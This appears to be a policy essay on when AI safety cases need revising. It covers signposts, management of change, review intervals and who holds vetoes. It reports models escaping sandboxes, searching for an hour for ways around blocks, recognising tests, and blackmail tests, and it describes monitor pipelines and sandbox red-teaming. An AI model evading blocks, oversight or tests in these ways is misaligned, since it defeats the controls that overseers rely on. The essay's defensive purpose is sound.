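*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, criticises most work on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the moment of release. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. The paper gives the example of aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the engines passed their final tests. A case written afterwards to justify a finished product can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

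The York researchers also object to turning safety arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case should change as people learn more. They are right that the argument should change, but a developer that can rewrite the whole case can also excuse whatever has just happened. It's safer to fix the signposts in advance and let only the argument change. For example, a developer may find a better explanation of why its sandbox is secure, but it shouldn't be able to decide after an escape that escapes no longer trigger a revision.

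To update a safety case, the developer needs a record of which claims depend on which assumptions. When a signpost appears, staff mark the assumption and every claim that relied on it as unsupported, then check whether the remaining evidence still supports the overall conclusion. If a model starts trying to get around blocks, a claim about its knowledge of biology may be unaffected, but a claim that its sandbox needs no monitoring would lose its support. The developer then has to restrict the system, find new evidence, or state that it is accepting more risk.

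Putting off these checks creates safety debt, by analogy with technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take a shortcut. If a developer's changes put 12 assumptions in doubt each month but its staff can recheck only ten, 24 will be waiting after a year, and some of the newer safety arguments will rely on them. Anthropic had this problem in the spring of 2026, when its staff made training environments faster than they could vet them, and it had to stop changes for about a month to catch up. A developer could limit the debt by refusing to widen a model's access while any assumption that its safety arguments depend on is overdue for a check.

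Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence about how well safety cases work, but add that practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, recommends structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would happen before release, which partly addresses the York criticism. OpenAI doubts that such documents can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

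Several of the guidelines pair a warning sign with a response. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block further progress. They should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to generate data or grade another model, to help them find which other safety cases a failure affects.

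The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The York researchers oppose dividing the safety case by stage because decisions at one stage affect the others. For instance, a fault in pretraining might show up only when customers give the model new tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. This covers more of the model's life, but the deployment context can also change without the model entering a new stage, as when staff who already use it let it run for a week instead of an hour.

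### When older industries require a new approval

Chemical plants have a procedure called management of change. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people, shows why they need it. The plant's managers had removed a leaking reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe, but nobody had properly checked whether the connection could withstand the forces on it. The pipe failed about two months later.

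American rules now require plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to assess changes before making them. Staff must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has authorised it. The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. Replacing a valve with one made of a different metal might therefore need an assessment. Temporary changes also need assessment, and a significant modification requires another safety review before the plant restarts.

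A developer should presume that a new version of a model is a real change rather than a replacement in kind, even though it accepts the same requests and fits into the same software. The specification for a valve covers the properties that matter for safety, but nobody has a comparable specification for a language model's behaviour. Exempting the replacement of a broken server with an identical one is much easier to justify.

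The aviation rule for changed products determines how much of an old approval still applies. A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft must normally meet current safety standards for the change and the areas it affects, but unaffected areas can keep their old approval. The manufacturer may use older standards if the change isn't significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception if meeting current standards would be impractical or add little to safety.

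The test about assumptions is the most useful for AI because it can apply even when the product looks the same, but it depends on somebody noticing that an assumption has failed. The 737 MAX was certified as a change to an existing aircraft, and Boeing kept its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond even after it made the MCAS flight-control software more powerful. In 2019, an international review of the MAX's certification recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft. Similarly, an AI developer that adds a payment tool to an agent should test the tool and recheck how the whole agent behaves.

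### Seven changes and how to respond to them

The table lists a suggested signpost and first response for each of seven kinds of change. The exact limits depend on the use, so a developer should set them before it knows the results.

| Change | Signpost | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | The model does something the safety case says it can't, or the length of task it can complete has doubled since the last full review | Repeat the tests behind the safety case before widening access |
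| Longer autonomy | A planned run is longer than any run in the safety tests | Cap the length of runs until longer tests are complete |
| New tools or access | The agent gets a permission that the safety case doesn't list | Withhold the permission until staff have tested the whole agent with it |
| Larger scale | At the upper bound on the failure rate, expected use would cause more failures than the developer has agreed to accept | Slow the growth in use, or gather more evidence |
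| Removed safeguard | Anyone switches off a safeguard, even for a test | Add another protection and check what relied on the old one |
| Saturated or recognised test | Nearly every model passes, or a model recognises the test more often than an agreed limit | Stop counting a pass as evidence and build a new test |
| Near miss | Only luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented serious harm | Pause that activity and search old logs for similar cases |

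The signpost for scale can be a number of runs. If an agent has completed 10,000 independent runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. A developer that will accept 30 failures a month can therefore allow up to 100,000 runs a month. Above that, the developer needs more evidence, even if neither the model nor its tools have changed.

A developer should compare each new version with the version in its last full review, not just with the previous one. If ten updates each increase the length of task an agent can complete by 10%, no single update comes close to doubling that length, but together they multiply it by about 2.6. NASA made this sort of mistake when it expanded what it considered normal damage after each damaged seal.

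Near misses also need a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would like OpenAI's guidelines to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. The developer could then learn about the model, as well as the safeguard, from each blocked attempt. Many more events would count as incidents, so the response should depend on what the model was trying to do.

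Several of these changes can occur together. When OpenAI ran the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, it used highly capable models and had switched off many of their usual safeguards. OpenAI removed these safeguards deliberately, so it could have treated their removal as a trigger for revision before the tests began. In a management-of-change review, it would at least have had to ask what would contain the agents instead, and whether anyone was monitoring them.

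### A full example: a blocked model gives up

The assumption that a blocked model gives up is too vague to test. A developer could rewrite it as "In runs of up to two hours with command-line access, this model stops or asks the user when it meets a block it has no permission to bypass." The developer would then need new evidence for anything outside these conditions, such as a three-hour run.

The developer next lists what relies on the assumption, which might include the sandbox's clean record, the approval prompts that users see, and a decision not to monitor certain tests. The assumption is vulnerable because training that rewards models for finishing hard tasks may also teach them to keep trying.

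To measure how persistently a model tries to get around obstacles, staff could write 300 varied tasks, each with a block such as a refused login. The model can always finish acceptably by reporting the block. Staff record whether it tries to get around the block, how long it keeps trying, and whether it is still trying when the test ends. The last of these is easy to overlook, but it matters because if every test stops after 10 minutes, a model that would keep trying for 11 minutes looks the same as one that would keep trying for a week.

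Suppose the current model tried to bypass the block in two of the 300 tasks and never kept trying for more than five minutes. The developer chooses two signposts for its successor: an attempt rate at least three times as high, or any run in which the model is still trying at the end. The new model then makes attempts in 12 tasks and is still trying when five of those tasks end. If the two models were equally likely to make attempts, an increase this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Both signposts have appeared, although the new model hasn't escaped from anything.

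The first response should be quick and easy to reverse. The developer could limit the new model to short runs, remove its network access, and have a monitor stop any run that tries a second route after an explicit refusal. Staff would then search the old model's logs to check whether the assumption had ever been true in actual use. They would also extend the tests until the model gives up by itself, and let it attack the sandbox under controlled conditions. In its November post, OpenAI describes a similar practice of using teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries, and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

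In the longer term, the developer might train the model on impossible tasks and reward it for saying that it can't do them. The developer should then test the model on new kinds of block, since Anthropic's blackmail tests showed that a model can improve on familiar scenarios without improving much elsewhere. The developer should also check whether the model recognises the blocks as tests, for example by comparing its behaviour in the tests with its behaviour when it was blocked in real work.

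Even if the repaired model makes no attempts in 300 new tasks, its attempt rate could still be as high as 1%. In a service where agents are blocked 10,000 times a day, that would mean up to 100 attempts a day. The developer should therefore replace the assumption with a more cautious one: a blocked model may search for a way around the barrier for as long as it runs, so the barrier must hold without the model's cooperation.

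This procedure would probably have helped with the long-running model that got out of its sandbox at OpenAI. It searched for about an hour, so even a ten-minute test with a similar block might have shown that it was still searching when time ran out. The right test is easier to design afterwards, though, and a tester might not have thought to include the conflicting instructions the model had been given.

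### Review dates and event triggers

A developer can review its assumptions on fixed dates, after particular events, or both. According to METR, nine of the twelve company frameworks it compared in December 2025 specified when or how often to run evaluations. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did both, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months' worth of improvements from further training and better ways of using the model.

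California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also calls for an annual assessment of the framework and more frequent attention to individual models. Under the framework it wrote to follow the Code and SB 53, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It also updates a report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. The framework's examples are further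 training that materially changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses or connections to other systems, and a serious incident.

OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work when users are about to switch to the new model. But some customers may keep using the old one, and a company that releases models every few weeks could often qualify. It would be better not to allow this exception twice in a row for the same model.

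Fixed review dates leave long gaps when AI is improving quickly. If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. Suppose the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months. It would double three times between annual reviews, so if agents could complete one-hour tasks at one review, they could complete eight-hour tasks by the next.

| Time between reviews | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Where this interval appears |
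|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | The shortest planned interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | The longest planned interval between those reports, and OpenAI's decisions about updating model reports |
| 12 months | 8 times | Reviews of safety frameworks under SB 53 and the EU Code |

The calculation shows only that a framework's assumptions about what models can do may be badly out of date by the time a review is due. An agent that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. Annual reviews cover the framework, and developers usually test individual models more often.

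The same formula shows how early a trigger needs to be. If a safeguard takes six months to build, the capability will grow by a factor of about 2.8 in the meantime. A developer that needs the safeguard for eight-hour tasks should start building it when agents can do tasks of just under three hours. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a version of this idea from Google DeepMind, whose policy is that senior review bodies will consider a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

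Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to letting companies continue development until they fail to convince auditors that a model is safe to deploy. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also points out that somebody could steal a company's research and misuse it even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. Early triggers reduce the first problem if the developer has correctly estimated how long it will take to halt development. The second problem requires triggers for the security of the company's research as well as for its models.

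Event triggers are faster than scheduled reviews, but they miss changes nobody has thought to watch for. A scheduled review gives people a reason to look for new assumptions and slow changes, such as customers gradually giving an agent more responsibility. A developer therefore needs both, with a scheduled review at least every few months while models are improving this fast.

### Keeping alarms and reviews manageable

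A system with many signposts will produce false alarms. Suppose a developer checks all seven changes in the table every month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The developer would get at least one false alarm in about 30% of months, and about four over a year. That would be tolerable if each took a day to investigate, but if each stopped training for two weeks, people would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarms.

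The remedy is to start with a response that takes little effort and do more only if reviewers can't explain the alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this for individual runs. Simple classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events. Serious cases then go to staff. The developer also needs to plant some real problems among the alarms, because a drop in confirmed cases could mean either that models are behaving better or that reviewers are dismissing alarms too quickly.

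A developer that repeats its whole safety case after every small update may end up with rushed reviews and tired staff. The exemptions in chemical plants and aviation help avoid this by letting people keep any evidence the change doesn't affect. OpenAI's governance framework also allows lighter tests after an update, separate from any full risk assessment, to check whether the model needs more safeguards or its report needs updating. A developer can also decide in advance what evidence would let it remove a precaution, so that the procedure doesn't only add new ones.

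Some thresholds are hard to measure. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it made measurability one of the five criteria for tracking a risk closely. This keeps the tests meaningful but can leave out a serious danger because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI's later governance framework has a better rule for such cases, which is to act as if a model may have crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out.

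OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit. But Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the values OpenAI published, because the company calculated them with internal code. Perplexity might be a useful early warning within one company, but it would be a poor trigger for revision by itself.

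Many of the changes in the table are easy to observe without measuring capability. A developer can tell whether it has given an agent a new tool, switched off a safeguard or allowed a longer run. Knowing that its old evidence didn't cover the change is enough reason to start a review, even if the developer doesn't know how dangerous the change is.

### Who decides that a trigger has fired

OpenAI's guidelines would give each of several senior leaders a veto over a training run. IT之家 reports that the leaders responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The vetoes are valuable because a single leader with doubts can stop the run, but all the leaders work for the company that wants the model. If performance reviews punish incidents, staff may also be reluctant to report them. The reviews should instead penalise missed checks and hidden near misses.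 Mowshowitz would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well.

Independent reviewers would have less to lose by stopping a run, but they would still face some pressure. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgements. Because the pressure to continue will be strong, he expects auditors to end up approving companies that carry on dangerously.

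This is a serious objection to using safety cases as the only restraint, but it is weaker against triggers. An auditor who may be unable to say whether an agent is safe can still check the logs to see whether its longest run exceeded the longest test. The judgement that follows a trigger is still open to pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The developer could make holding back the default by giving each permission an expiry date. If a trigger fires and the reviewers haven't approved new evidence by that date, the agent loses the permission until they do.
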